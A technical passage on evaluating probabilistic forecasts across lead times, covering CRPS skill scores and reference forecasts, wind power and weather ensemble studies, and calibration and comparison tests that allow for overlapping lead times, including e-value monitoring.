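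When two models forecast the same outcomes, an evaluator can also compare their discrimination from their recalibrated scores, because S_cal equals uncertainty minus discrimination. *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2025) compares HRRR, a high-resolution US weather model, with GraphCast-GFS, a machine-learning model, in this way. With a CRPS weighted towards heavy rain, HRRR discriminated better six hours ahead for every size of surrounding area in the study. Its advantage shrank with lead time, and from 24 hours GraphCast-GFS discriminated better in one of these comparisons.

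The uncertainty term is constant only if the reference is too. Siegert recommends a stronger reference than climatology when the outcomes have a trend or persist over time. In his forecasts of average summer temperature, replacing climatology with a persistence forecast reduced uncertainty from 0.215 to 0.179 K and discrimination from 0.079 to 0.043 K, and left miscalibration unchanged. But persistence forecasts get worse as the lead time grows, so with persistence as the reference, the uncertainty term would rise with lead time.

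A seasonal climatology avoids this difficulty because it depends on the target date and not on the lead time. It also removes credit for knowing the season. Suppose output exceeds half of capacity on 20% of summer days and 60% of winter days. A constant forecast of 40% has a Brier score of 0.24, and a forecast of the seasonal frequency scores 0.20. With the constant forecast as the reference, a forecaster who knows only the season therefore gets a discrimination of 0.04 at every lead time.

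### When the target times don't match

Suppose outcomes and forecast errors are twice as large in winter as in summer, and an archive contains short-range forecasts only for winter and long-range forecasts only for summer. Both sets are calibrated, with ρ = 1 at the short lead time and ρ = 0.5 at the long one. The short-range forecasts have a CRPS of 1.13 and the long-range ones 0.75, so forecasts appear to improve by a third as the lead time grows. On the same winter days, the long-range forecasts would have scored 1.49. The mismatch between seasons is visible in the uncertainty terms, which are 1.60 for winter and 0.80 for summer. Dividing each score by its uncertainty term would correct the comparison here, but not if winter weather were also easier or harder to predict.

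Issuing forecasts only once a day creates a less obvious mismatch. If a forecaster issues solar power forecasts at midnight, her 12-hour forecast is always for noon and her 24-hour forecast is always for midnight, when output is zero and a perfect score is easy to get. A curve of her score against lead time would mostly show the daily cycle. She can still compare lead times that differ by a multiple of 24 hours, such as 12, 36 and 60 hours. If she issues a new forecast every six hours, she can also compare forecasts for noon at lead times of 6, 12, 18 and 24 hours.

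Even when forecasts at every lead time share the same issue dates, their target dates differ slightly. Wang, Zhang and Hou (2026), in *Post-processing probabilities of exceeding historical heat records*, used 292 daily issue dates from 15 March to 31 December 2022. Their day 1 forecasts cover those dates, but their day 10 forecasts cover 24 March to 9 January. Only nine of the 292 target dates differ, which would barely affect most mean scores. But records are rare, and for a rare event the uncertainty term p(1 − p) is almost proportional to the event's frequency p. If one warm spell in those nine days raised the frequency of records by 10%, uncertainty would also rise by nearly 10%. Wang and colleagues therefore treat a lower recalibrated Brier score as a sign of better discrimination only when the event frequency is the same.

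To match target times exactly, the evaluator keeps only the target times that have a forecast at every lead time. For lead times up to a week, the forecast archive must start a week before the first target time. If data links fail mostly during storms, this rule removes many of the hours that are hardest to forecast. The comparison between lead times is still fair, but the scores are too optimistic for storms.

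## How scores change from minutes to a week ahead

Once an evaluator has matched the target times, a CRPS that rises with lead time shows that the forecasts get worse, but not whether they are good for their lead time. An error of 10% of capacity is poor half an hour ahead but excellent a week ahead. Evaluators therefore compare the score with that of a simple reference forecast.

### Skill scores and the choice of reference

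If a forecast has the mean score S and the reference has the mean score S_ref, the skill score is

(S_ref − S) / (S_ref − S_perfect),

where S_perfect is the score of a perfect forecast. For the CRPS and the pinball loss S_perfect is zero, so the skill is 1 − S/S_ref. A perfect forecast has a skill of 100%, a forecast no better than the reference has 0%, and a worse one has a negative skill. The logarithmic score has no best possible value, because a density can be arbitrarily high, so evaluators usually report the plain difference from the reference.

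The CRPS values in this table are invented and are given as shares of a wind farm's capacity. Persistence here means using the latest measured output as a single-value forecast.

| Lead time | Forecast | Persistence | Climatology | Skill against persistence | Skill against climatology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 0.025 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 17% | 86% |
| 7 days | 0.165 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 45% | 8% |

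The forecast's skill seems to rise with lead time when measured against persistence, from 17% at 30 minutes to 45% at seven days, but to nearly vanish when measured against climatology, from 86% to 8%. This is because persistence is hard to beat at 30 minutes, when output has rarely changed much, and easy to beat at seven days, while the reverse is true of climatology. A provider could impress customers by quoting 86% for the short lead time and 45% for the long one, but 17% and 8% are fairer because they use the stronger reference at each lead time.

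Dantas and Browell follow this principle by comparing their method with whichever of two established methods had the lower CRPS for the same farm, test period and lead time. Nobody could have made that choice in advance, since it depends on the test results, so the comparison slightly favours the established methods.

### Why the reference should be a distribution

A single-value forecast is a weak reference for a probabilistic forecast because adding some spread around the value could lower its score. The CRPS of a single value is its absolute error. If the errors are normal with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the expected CRPS is σ√(2/π). Replacing the value with a normal distribution centered on it, with standard deviation σ, lowers the expected CRPS by a factor of √2, to σ/√π.

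In the invented example, this would lower the CRPS of persistence at 30 minutes from 0.030 to 0.021, so the forecast's skill would be −18% instead of 17%. Real wind power errors aren't normal, but the gain from adding spread is similar. When Huang and colleagues tested their model on six British turbines, its CRPS was 0.73 times the absolute error of its median, close to the 0.71 for normal errors. An easy way to add spread is to shift the latest value by recent persistence errors, as Gneiting and colleagues did for wind speed.

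The best reference also changes with lead time. The next table gives the expected CRPS of three references as a multiple of climatology's. It assumes that output is normally distributed and that the correlation between values h hours apart is 0.97ʰ. The blend is a normal distribution whose centre moves from the latest value towards the long-run mean as the correlation falls.

| Lead time | Persistence, single value | Persistence with correct spread | Blend of persistence and climatology |
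|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 1 hour | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 4 hours | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| 24 hours | 1.44 | 1.02 | 0.88 |
| 7 days | 1.99 | 1.41 | 1.00 |

If r is the correlation at a given lead time, the three columns are 2√(1 − r), √(2(1 − r)) and √(1 − r²). The single value becomes worse than climatology after about nine hours, and persistence with the correct spread becomes worse after about 23 hours. The blend is never worse than climatology.

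A reference that uses persistence for the first 23 hours and climatology after that is weak around the switch, where the blend's CRPS is 13% lower than that of either. Against this reference, a model that only blends the two would show a skill of 13% about a day ahead and almost none at 15 minutes or a week. A peak in skill at intermediate lead times can therefore come entirely from the choice of reference.

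A single-valued forecast with normal errors has a worse CRPS than climatology once it explains less than half of the variance, even if it still contains useful information. Real weather forecasts show a similar pattern. *XAURORA* (Walt, Kofinas and colleagues, 2026) turned Aurora, an AI weather model that issues a single forecast, into an ensemble. On scores for extreme temperatures, Aurora became worse than climatology about five days ahead for cold extremes and nine days ahead for hot ones. The ensemble, Xaurora, stayed better than climatology up to 15 days ahead.

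### Averaging over lead times

A CRPS averaged over all lead times mostly measures performance at the longest ones. In the invented example, a 10% improvement lowers the CRPS by 0.0025 at 30 minutes and by 0.0165 at seven days, so it affects the average 6.6 times as much at seven days.

Long lead times also far outnumber short ones. Hourly forecasts for a week have 168 lead times, and only six of them are in the first six hours. If the CRPS averages 0.05 over those six and 0.13 over the rest, the first six hours account for 1.4% of the total. Halving the CRPS in those hours would lower the weekly mean by only 0.7%.

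Averaging the skill scores instead gives every lead time the same weight, but can produce quite a different result. In the example, the two skill scores against persistence average 31%, whereas the skill calculated from the two mean CRPS values is 42%.

Averaging ratios can also give contradictory results. If forecaster A's CRPS is half of B's at one lead time and twice B's at another, the mean ratio is 1.25 whichever forecaster is the reference, so each looks 25% worse than the other. The geometric mean of the ratios is 1, which correctly shows a tie.

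Plotting the score against lead time avoids these problems. If a user needs a single number, the evaluator can average the score over the lead times that matter for the decision. For example, a producer who bids at noon for the whole next day needs forecasts from 12 to 36 hours ahead.

### From 15 minutes to four hours

The CRPS rises fastest at the shortest lead times. In the simple model above, the blend's CRPS doubles between 15 minutes and one hour, and more than half of its rise over the week happens in the first six hours.

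In the model, the blend is the best possible forecast from past output alone, yet it beats persistence with the correct spread by less than 1% at one hour and by 3% at four hours. Larger gains need other information, such as measurements from farms upwind. This fits Pinson's observation that simple autoregressive models are difficult to beat less than two hours ahead.

Huang and colleagues forecast output for each quarter of an hour up to four hours ahead. Their model uses the previous 16 hours of output and local weather measurements, but no weather forecast. The table compares its CRPS with that of the best general time series model in each test.

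| Test sites | Wind power model | Best general model | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 127 simulated US sites | 1.117 MW | 1.435 MW | 22% |
| Six real British turbines | 0.159 MW | 0.162 MW | 2% |

The British result is the better guide to performance at a real wind farm, because the model was trained on simulated US data like that used in the larger test. Part of the model's advantage may also come from its inputs, since most of the general models received only past power output.

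Neither result shows whether the model beats persistence. Huang and colleagues don't include persistence in the comparison, and they average the CRPS over all 16 lead times. In the simple model the score rises almost fourfold over that range, so a model could do worse than persistence at 15 minutes and still have the better average. To settle the question, they would need to report the CRPS at each lead time for both the model and a persistence forecast with a realistic spread.

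### British wind farms from six hours to a week

Dantas and Browell's forecasts start at six hours ahead, and their models use weather forecasts but no recent measurements of output. Therefore, neither their results nor those of Huang and colleagues show the lead time at which weather forecasts become more useful than the latest measurements.

Dantas and Browell used data from 2019 to 2023 for 73 wind farms, 34 onshore and 39 offshore. They tested forecasts for 2021, 2022 and 2023 at lead times from 6 to 162 hours, in six-hour steps, and always trained the models on earlier years. They left out periods when the grid operator had changed a farm's output and assumed the forecaster knew how much capacity was available. A forecaster who also had to predict outages and grid restrictions would get worse scores.

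One established method uses a single high-resolution weather forecast from ECMWF to estimate 19 quantiles of power output. It uses a separate model for each quantile and lead time, for a total of 513 models per farm. The established ensemble method converts each of ECMWF's 50 ensemble members into a power value, then uses the mean and spread of those values to fit a gamma distribution, which is skewed.

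The single-forecast method had the lower CRPS at short lead times, but the ensemble method had the lower score from around four days ahead onshore and three days offshore. At some offshore farms, the ensemble method was better at every lead time.

Dantas and Browell attribute this pattern to two sources of uncertainty. One is the conversion from weather to power, which they measure by the interquartile range of the power predicted from a single ensemble member, averaged over the members. The other is the weather, which they measure by the interquartile range of the members' median power forecasts. Conversion uncertainty changes little with lead time, apart from a daily cycle, while weather uncertainty keeps growing. Weather uncertainty typically becomes larger than conversion uncertainty after two to three days, and sooner offshore than onshore, but the timing varies a lot between farms.

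To see how much ignoring either source of uncertainty worsens a forecast, suppose that the two are independent and that the conversion uncertainty has a standard deviation of 1 at every lead time.

| Standard deviation from weather | Total standard deviation | Shortfall if the forecaster ignores weather | Shortfall if the forecaster ignores conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.12 | 11% | 55% |
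| 1 | 1.41 | 29% | 29% |
| 2 | 2.24 | 55% | 11% |

The established methods account at least partly for both sources of uncertainty. The single-forecast method has separate models for each lead time, so it can learn how large weather errors usually are at each one, but it can't identify which days are unusually uncertain. The gamma distribution in the ensemble method can include some extra spread for the conversion, but this spread is the same in all weather, while the real uncertainty depends on the wind speed.

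The benefit of using an ensemble also depends on how the forecaster combines its members. Dantas and Browell also tested a method that predicts quantiles from each member and averages them across members. Its scores worsened quickly with lead time, as those of the single-forecast method did. In the weather front example, if half the members predict the low range and half the high one, averaging their quantiles gives a uniform distribution from 0.45 to 0.55, a range where the output cannot be. The expected CRPS of this distribution is 0.38. Averaging the members' CDFs instead gives the correct two-peaked distribution, which has an expected CRPS of 0.21.

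Dantas and Browell propose smoothing the ensemble with bell curves and then correcting the calibration of the result. Their method did about as well on the first day as the single-forecast method restricted to similar weather inputs, and better from two days ahead. Their method also beat the established ensemble method up to one day ahead. However, the single-forecast method with its full inputs was the best choice up to a day ahead.

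The difference in inputs also affects the crossover at three or four days. The archived ensemble data had values every six hours, a half-degree grid, and wind only at 10 metres above the ground. The single forecast had hourly values for the first 90 hours, a tenth-of-a-degree grid, and wind at 100 metres as well, which is closer to turbine hub height. With equally detailed ensemble data, the crossover would probably come earlier.

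Average scores also hid some of the ensemble's value. Suppose the weather is unusually uncertain one day in ten. On those days, an ensemble method has a CRPS of 0.132 and a single-forecast method has 0.150. On the other days, their scores are 0.052 and 0.050. Both methods then have a mean CRPS of 0.060, although the ensemble method is 12% better on the days when a grid operator most needs a good forecast.

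Dantas and Browell looked for this effect by scoring only the times when the ensemble's spread was high compared with its past values. At these times, with similar inputs for all methods, their method beat the best established one at every lead time, including the first two days, where it had no clear gain in average CRPS. The test covers only 2021 because the restricted single-forecast method took so much computing. Choosing cases this way does not cause the forecaster's dilemma, since the ensemble's spread is known before the outcome.

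### Spread and error in weather ensembles

Meteorologists often check the spread of an ensemble by comparing it with the error of the ensemble mean. If an ensemble of M members is reliable and its members have variance σ², the squared error of its mean averages σ²(1 + 1/M). The extra σ²/M arises because the mean of a few members is itself uncertain. Walt and colleagues subtract it, so their spread–error ratio is

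√(mean σ²) / √(mean [(ensemble mean − outcome)² − σ²/M]).

A ratio below 1 means too little spread, and a ratio above 1 means too much. Without the correction, a perfect five-member ensemble would have a ratio of 0.91 instead of 1.

The ratio compares only two averages, so it can equal 1 for a bad forecast. The normal forecast of the weather front has the correct mean and variance and gets a ratio of exactly 1. An ensemble that is too wide on some days and too narrow on others can also get a ratio of 1.

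An ensemble's lack of spread is often clearest at short lead times because ensembles leave out some sources of error. Suppose the missing error has a standard deviation of 1, and the spread the ensemble does represent grows with lead time from 0.5 to 1 and then to 3. The ratio of spread to error rises from 0.45 to 0.71 and then to 0.95, although the ensemble still leaves out the same error. Wind power ensembles have this problem when they ignore the error in converting weather to power. At very long lead times, the members and the outcome all behave like random draws from climatology. The ratio then approaches 1 if the model's long-run weather is realistic, however poor the spread was at the start.

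In forecasts for 2022, Xaurora's ensemble spread was generally too small, especially at short lead times, but about right 15 days ahead. Walt and colleagues note that the model does not account for uncertainty about the current state of the atmosphere. All ensemble members start from the same conditions and differ only through random noise the model adds.

Xaurora's CRPS nevertheless stayed close to those of two operational ensembles, ECMWF's physical one and a version of the AI model GenCast. The comparison with GenCast is less exact because its forecasts had different start times. A small CRPS gap is weak evidence that the spread is right, because a normal forecast with 80% of the correct standard deviation has an expected CRPS only 1% worse than that of the correct forecast.

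Walt and colleagues then rescaled each ensemble member's distance from the mean, with factors that depended on the variable, the lead time and the spatial scale of the weather pattern. They fitted the factors to 2021 data. In 2022 the correction improved the CRPS by up to 15% and brought the overall ratio close to 1. The ensemble was still overconfident wherever its original spread was small, because the correction didn't depend on the location or the weather situation.

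Experiments with Xaurora also show why the accuracy of the ensemble mean is a poor substitute for the CRPS. One version, trained to minimise absolute error, had an ensemble mean about 2% more accurate five days ahead, but its CRPS was 10% to 11% worse.

Bonev, Kurth and colleagues (2025) tested FourCastNet 3, an AI ensemble, with 50 members on forecasts for 2020. The ensemble had slightly too much spread for the first 24 hours, then too little, and gradually approached the right amount. Its CRPS was better than that of ECMWF's physical ensemble and almost as good as GenCast's.

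FourCastNet 3 also omits uncertainty about the starting conditions, which Bonev and colleagues leave for future work, so this omission does not always lead to too little spread. The model adds random noise at every six-hour step, and training on a loss based on the CRPS may have made this noise large enough to compensate for the missing uncertainty.

The evidence on whether ECMWF's physical ensemble has the right spread at short lead times depends on what the forecasts are compared with. Maia, Castro-Camilo and Browell (2026), in *Probabilistic forecasting of weather-driven faults in electricity networks*, cite a 2009 seminar paper for the view that its spread is often slightly too large one to two days ahead. Dantas and Browell write that weather ensembles usually have too little spread compared with observations at a particular place. Both can be true, because a measurement at one site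 includes local variations that a model with a coarse grid cannot represent, so the error is larger there than for an average over a grid cell. An ensemble with a spread-to-error ratio near 1 for gridded weather may therefore still have too little spread at a wind farm.

The CRPS at each lead time also doesn't measure how the forecast values at different hours are related. Bonev and colleagues point out that shuffling the members separately at each location would leave the CRPS unchanged, even though the resulting weather maps would be physically impossible. Shuffling them separately at each lead time would likewise leave the curve of CRPS against lead time unchanged, but no member would still describe a possible course of the weather.

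### Extreme quantiles in forecasts of network faults

Network operators need forecasts of rare events, such as storms that damage many power lines at once. Maia and colleagues forecast the daily number of faults in ten districts of Scotland, northern England and Wales, up to four days ahead. They model ordinary fault counts with quantile regression and very high counts with a generalised Pareto distribution adapted to whole numbers.

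This model's input was either a single high-resolution weather forecast, a 50-member ensemble, or a combination of the two. In the combination, the single forecast has half the total weight at lead time zero. Its weight then falls steadily until, at 72 hours, it has the same weight as each ensemble member.

Maia and colleagues averaged the pinball loss over seven levels: 5%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 95%, 99% and 99.9%. The average loss rose only modestly over the four days. The combination did best, especially in the first 48 hours, and the single forecast on its own did worst in most districts.

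In the wind farm study, by contrast, a single forecast gave the best results at first. The difference probably comes from how the models were trained. The wind power model was trained on past forecasts at each lead time, so it could allow for their typical errors, but the fault model was trained on a reconstruction of past weather, so it treats a single forecast as correct.

The modest rise in the loss suggests that most of the uncertainty lies in how many faults a given storm causes. Maia and colleagues cite research with a similar finding, that errors in the weather forecast added little to the total error of a model of power cuts in the northeastern US.

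The average loss over seven levels contains very little information about the extreme ones. If fault counts roughly followed an exponential distribution, the 99% and 99.9% levels together would account for less than 5% of the expected total loss. Suppose a forecaster issued the true 99% quantile as her 99.9% quantile. Outcomes would exceed it ten times as often as they should, and her loss at that level would almost double, but her average loss over the seven levels would rise by only 0.6%.

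Maia and colleagues also tested the fault model in simulations, where they knew the true quantiles. In one set of 1,000 simulations, the true 99.9% quantile averaged about 24 faults. Quantile regression alone had a root mean squared error of 14.2 faults at that level, and adding the Pareto tail reduced it to 2.7. At the 95% level, adding the tail reduced the error only from 2.2 to 2.0. The simulated data had a Pareto tail, which favours the new method. The simulations also included no weather forecast errors, so they don't show the effect of lead time.

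To measure that effect, an evaluator would have to plot the loss at the 99% and 99.9% levels separately for each lead time. Six years of daily forecasts cover about 2,200 days, so only about two outcomes per district should exceed a correct 99.9% quantile. Pooling the ten districts would raise this to about 22, but many would come from the same few storms. At the 99% level, the pooled count would be about 220, which makes comparing lead times more realistic.

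## Testing forecasts whose lead times overlap

To conclude that a forecast is miscalibrated a week ahead, or that one forecaster beats another, an evaluator needs to know how large a difference chance alone would produce. The calibration tests described so far mostly treat outcomes as independent. That assumption is reasonable for ideal forecasts one step ahead, but it is badly wrong for hourly forecasts issued a week ahead and makes good ones look miscalibrated.

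### Why ideal forecasts err together

Suppose a forecaster issues one forecast at noon on Monday for noon the following Monday, and another an hour later for 13:00 the following Monday. If an unexpected storm forms on Thursday and lasts for days, both forecasts will probably be far off. Their lead times overlap by 167 hours, so events in those hours that the forecaster could not foresee can affect both errors. Forecasts issued at least 168 hours apart have no such overlap, because the forecaster already knows the first outcome when she issues the second.

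A random walk is a simple model of output in which each hour's change is an independent shock, though it ignores the limits at zero and full capacity. Under this model, the error of an ideal forecast h hours ahead is the sum of h shocks. Two such forecasts issued k hours apart have h − k shocks in common, so the correlation between their errors is 1 − k/h, which falls linearly to zero at k = h.

When lead times overlap, the PIT values and quantile hits of h-step-ahead forecasts can be dependent up to lag h − 1, even if every forecast is ideal. If the forecasts are imperfect, the dependence can last longer. For example, if the forecast is always the climatological distribution, output that is below the median this hour will probably be below it next hour too, whatever the lead time.

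### What a year of hourly forecasts is worth

Assume that the correlation between hits also falls in a straight line to zero at lag h. If n is much larger than h, the variance of the mean of n hits at level τ is approximately

[τ(1 − τ)/n] × [1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/h)],

where k runs from 1 to h − 1. The sum equals (h − 1)/2, so the second bracket equals h. The n forecasts therefore carry about as much information about coverage as n/h independent ones. A year of hourly forecasts 168 hours ahead is worth 8,760/168, or about 52 independent cases.

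The table illustrates this for a correct 90% quantile. The last column gives the chance, under a normal approximation, that a 5% test that wrongly assumes independence will reject the quantile.

| Lead time | Equivalent independent cases | Standard error of coverage | False rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 8,760 | 0.3 points | 5% |
| 6 hours | 1,460 | 0.8 points | 42% |
| 24 hours | 365 | 1.6 points | 69% |
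| 72 hours | 122 | 2.7 points | 82% |
| 168 hours | 52 | 4.2 points | 88% |

The straight-line assumption makes the standard error somewhat too large, because hits are less closely correlated than the errors behind them. For normal errors from a random walk, the standard error at 168 hours is about 3.2 points. In the earlier model of wind output, where the correlation between values h hours apart is 0.97ʰ, it is about 1.9 points. Even with this smaller standard error, the test that assumes independence rejects correct forecasts about 74% of the time.

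Issuing forecasts more often helps little. With one week-ahead forecast a day, h is 7 and a year of forecasts is equivalent to 365/7 independent cases, which is again about 52. Under the straight-line assumption, reducing the standard error to one point would take 900 independent cases, or 17 years.

### Calibration tests that allow for dependence

The simplest remedy is to test only every h-th forecast. Under the straight-line assumption this loses almost nothing, since 52 independent forecasts give the same standard error as all 8,760. The loss is large if the dependence fades faster, as in the 0.97ʰ model, where the standard error would rise from 1.9 points to 4.2. Testing every 168th hourly forecast also covers only one hour of one weekday, so a test of electricity price forecasts that starts at noon on a Monday would include no evenings.

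Another option is to keep every forecast and estimate the variance from the data. The evaluator replaces the ordinary variance with the long-run variance,

γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + γ₂ + … + γ₍ₕ₋₁₎),

where γₖ is the covariance between values k steps apart. The cost is that a year of data gives noisy estimates of 167 covariances, and their sum can even be negative. Giving longer lags smaller weights can prevent this, but it may leave out some of the dependence. Knüppel and colleagues use standard errors of this kind in their score-based test of auto-calibration.

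A block bootstrap needs no formula for the variance. It builds artificial records by drawing blocks of consecutive forecasts at random, which preserves the dependence inside each block. The blocks have to be much longer than the lead time. A year contains only 13 four-week blocks that don't overlap, so the artificial records can't vary much.

Knüppel (2015), in *Evaluating the Calibration of Multi-Step-Ahead Density Forecasts Using Raw Moments*, proposes a test that allows for dependence but needs no bootstrap. It first rescales each PIT value to

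y = √12 × (PIT − ½).

If the PIT values are uniform, the averages of y, y², y³ and y⁴ should be close to 0, 1, 0 and 1.8. Let D be the vector of differences between the observed and expected averages, and Ω the long-run covariance matrix of the four powers. The test statistic is n D′Ω⁻¹D. In large samples, it exceeds 9.49 about 5% of the time for correct forecasts.

This test can detect that the normal forecast of the weather front is miscalibrated, which Berkowitz's test missed, because the average of y² for that forecast is about 1.39 instead of 1. The test can't detect the unfocused forecaster's errors, because that forecaster's PIT values are exactly uniform.

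An earlier version of the paper, Knüppel (2011), reports extensive simulations. With 200 outcomes, a version of the test that used normal-transformed PIT values and all four moments rejected correct forecasts 13% to 35% of the time. With the rescaling above, and with the covariances between odd and even powers set to zero, the rate never rose much above 7%. The four-moment test also did best overall at detecting a three-peaked forecast whose mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis matched those of the true normal distribution.

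No test could make up for a short, strongly dependent record. With 50 outcomes and a correlation of 0.9 between neighbours, the best test detected an error of half a standard deviation in the forecast mean only 11% of the time.

Knüppel also examined the common shortcut of using Berkowitz's test without requiring ρ to be zero. The shortcut assumes that dependence fades gradually, as in an autoregressive model, whereas for ideal forecasts it stops at lag h. In one simulation where dependence stopped in this way, the false rejection rate settled at 2.3% instead of 5% as the sample grew.

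Ensemble forecasts raise the same problem. *Assessing the reliability of ensemble forecasting systems under serial dependence* (2018) states that existing tests for flat rank histograms all assumed independent ranks, and develops tests that allow for correlation. *Reliability diagrams for non-parametric density forecasts of continuous variables* (Pinson, McSharry and Madsen, 2010) also accounts for serial correlation. If the data are equivalent to 52 independent cases, a 95% band around the diagonal should extend about 8 percentage points either side of the 90% level. A band that treats every case as independent would extend only 0.6 points.

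### Comparing two forecasters at one lead time

Dependence also affects score comparisons. The Diebold–Mariano test, from 1995, starts from the score differences

dₜ = S(Fₜ, yₜ) − S(Gₜ, yₜ),

where F and G are two forecasters' distributions for the same outcome. Its statistic is √n times the mean difference, divided by the square root of the estimated long-run variance. If the forecasters are equally good on average, the statistic is roughly standard normal in a large sample. A value below −1.96 favours F at the 5% level, and one above 1.96 favours G.

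Suppose two week-ahead forecasts of wind power differ in mean CRPS by 0.002 of capacity over a year, and the hourly differences have a standard deviation of 0.03. If the evaluator assumes the hourly differences are independent, the test statistic is 6.2 in absolute value, which looks like overwhelming evidence. If the correlation between differences instead falls linearly to zero at a lag of 168 hours, the statistic is only 0.5.

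*ForeComp* (2026), a paper on a software package for such tests, explains that the original version of the test sums the covariances up to lag h − 1. This cutoff follows from the theory of ideal forecasts, but the two forecasts being compared are rarely both ideal. Lerch and colleagues accept that the differences may be dependent at longer lags, but still consider the cutoff reasonable in practice.

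The estimated variance is uncertain, so the normal threshold of 1.96 is too low in small samples. *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence* (2024) describes a remedy that accounts for this uncertainty. In one version, the threshold comes from a t distribution with 2m degrees of freedom, where m controls the amount of smoothing in the variance estimate. With m = 5, the threshold rises to 2.23.

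The choice of estimator can change the result of the test. *Prediction intervals for economic fixed-event forecasts* (2022) compares forecasts using score differences averaged over eight lead times in each of 33 years. For GDP, three versions of the test gave p-values of around 5%, but a fourth gave 19.2%. For inflation, all four gave p-values below 0.5%. An evaluator should choose which version to use before seeing the results, and treat a conclusion that holds under only one version as weak.

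### Comparing many lead times

An evaluator who runs a separate 5% test at each of 168 hourly lead times should expect about eight false rejections if the two forecasters are equally good. These usually come in runs, because scores at neighbouring lead times are closely related. A run of false rejections from 60 to 67 hours could easily look like a real advantage on the third day.

Dividing the significance level by 168 limits the chance of any false rejection to 5% but raises the two-sided threshold from 1.96 to about 3.6. That threshold is stricter than necessary when the tests are so closely related.

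Quaedvlieg (2021), in *Multi-Horizon Forecast Comparison*, proposes testing all lead times jointly. One of his tests is for better average performance over the lead times, so gains at some can make up for losses at others. The evaluator averages the score differences over lead times and tests the resulting series. The choice of weights affects the result, because a plain average of CRPS differences mostly reflects the longest lead times.

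Quaedvlieg's other test checks whether the new model is better at every lead time. Its statistic is the smallest of the separate Diebold–Mariano statistics, signed so that positive values favour the new model. The software package forecastdom implements both tests and obtains the thresholds from a block bootstrap.

Monschang, Trede and Wilfling (2023), in *Multi-horizon uniform superior predictive ability revisited*, show that the second test rejects far too often and that its thresholds should come from the standard normal distribution. To see why, suppose the two models tie at one lead time and the new model is far better at all the others. The smallest statistic is then almost always the one from the tie. That statistic is standard normal, so a one-sided 5% test needs a threshold of 1.64.

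A threshold calculated as if the models tied at every lead time would be much lower, because the smallest of many statistics is usually negative. With ten independent lead times, the threshold would be −0.65, and the test would wrongly declare the new model better at all of them 74% of the time. When Monschang and colleagues repeated Quaedvlieg's comparison of two ways to make multi-step forecasts, they found his results on whether one was better at every lead time inconclusive.

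One lead time with a small or uncertain advantage is enough to prevent the corrected test from rejecting. An evaluator who expects an advantage only at some lead times, or only in some periods, needs a different joint test. *Forecasting Inflation with Microdata* (2026) searches over all starting months, ending months and lead times for a period in which one method did better. It raises the threshold to allow for the size of the search, using a bootstrap that accounts for the dependence between lead times.

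Comparing lead times can also test a single forecaster. The expected pinball loss of an optimal forecast can't fall as the lead time grows, so Fosten and colleagues outline a joint test of whether the forecaster's expected loss ever does.

### Monitoring forecasts with e-values

A grid operator may want to check calibration after every new outcome and act as soon as it fails. Ordinary tests are unsuitable for this because their 5% error rate applies to a single test at a time fixed in advance. An operator who keeps repeating the test will eventually reject a correct forecast.

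An e-value is a nonnegative measure of evidence against calibration, with an expected value of at most 1 if the forecasts are calibrated. It can be read as the money returned by a €1 bet against calibration at fair odds. For example, a bet might return €1.50 if the PIT value is below 0.25 or above 0.75, and €0.50 otherwise. If PIT values are uniform, both results are equally likely and the expected return is €1.

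When forecasts are one step ahead, the bettor can stake all her money on each new forecast, which multiplies the e-values. If the forecasts are calibrated, her chance of ever turning €1 into €20 is at most 1 in 20, however long she plays. She can therefore stop and reject calibration at the 5% level as soon as she has €20. If the forecasts are so narrow that 70% of PIT values fall in the outer quarters, she typically reaches €20 after about 40 forecasts.

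Arnold and colleagues choose the bets by fitting a density to past PIT values. The return on the next bet is the height of this density at the next PIT value. In simulations with 360 independent outcomes, their e-values detected errors in spread more often than the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test did, but were less sensitive to bias.

Multiplying the returns no longer guarantees a valid e-value when lead times overlap. If two PIT values were always identical, the product of the returns would be 1.5² or 0.5² with equal probability, even though each PIT value is uniform. Its average would be 1.25, but an e-value's expected value can be at most 1 under the null hypothesis. Arnold and colleagues therefore divide the forecasts among h bettors, each of whom bets on every h-th forecast and so knows the result of her last bet before placing the next. The average of their fortunes is a valid e-value at any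 date fixed in advance.

Continuous monitoring needs a further correction. The evaluator records the highest fortune each bettor has reached so far, averages these h values, and rejects calibration at level α once the average reaches

2.718 × ln(h)/α.

For h = 168 and a 5% level, the threshold is 279 instead of 20. In the example, a typical bettor would need about 74 forecasts to reach it. With hourly forecasts a week ahead, each bettor gets one result a week, so detection would take well over a year, compared with 40 hours for forecasts one hour ahead. A few lucky bettors could raise the average sooner. With one forecast a day, h is 7 and the threshold falls to 106, but each bettor still gets only one result a week.

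Arnold and colleagues tested statistically corrected weather forecasts at 22 German stations, 24, 48 and 72 hours ahead. At the end of 2011, the e-value for one-day-ahead wind forecasts at Schwerin was above 10 million, enough to reject calibration. The direction of the forecasts' bias then changed, so bets that had been winning began to lose. The final e-value was close to zero and the PIT histogram for the whole period looked nearly flat, although the forecasts had been biased throughout. A falling e-value is therefore not evidence that forecasts have improved.

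The same idea can help choose between forecasting methods. In *Sequential Scoring Rule Evaluation for Forecast Method Selection*, Frazier and Poskitt (2025) develop a rule for comparing two methods' scores as outcomes arrive and stopping once the evidence is strong enough.

### Inflation forecasts up to a year ahead

Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026), in *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*, applied e-values to monthly forecasts 1, 3, 6 and 12 months ahead. These lead times are much longer than a week, but the study shows how the method works when lead times overlap by up to 11 steps. They compared nine models, with 470 forecasts for the US, 305 for Switzerland and 175 for the euro area at the shortest lead time.

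The table compares some of the cumulative e-values with p-values from the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test over the whole period. The dynamic factor model summarises many economic series in a few common factors. The no-change model centres a normal distribution on the latest inflation rate.

| Forecast | Lead time | Kolmogorov–Smirnov p-value | Evidence from e-values |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, dynamic factor model | 1 month | 0.97 | About 10⁴ in the 1990s, then falling |
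| Euro area, dynamic factor model | 1 month | 0.82 | Near 1 until late 2022, then about 10⁷ |
| US, rolling mean | 1 month | Near 0 | About 10³⁴ |
| US, no-change model | 3 to 12 months | 0.001 to 0.005 | Weak |
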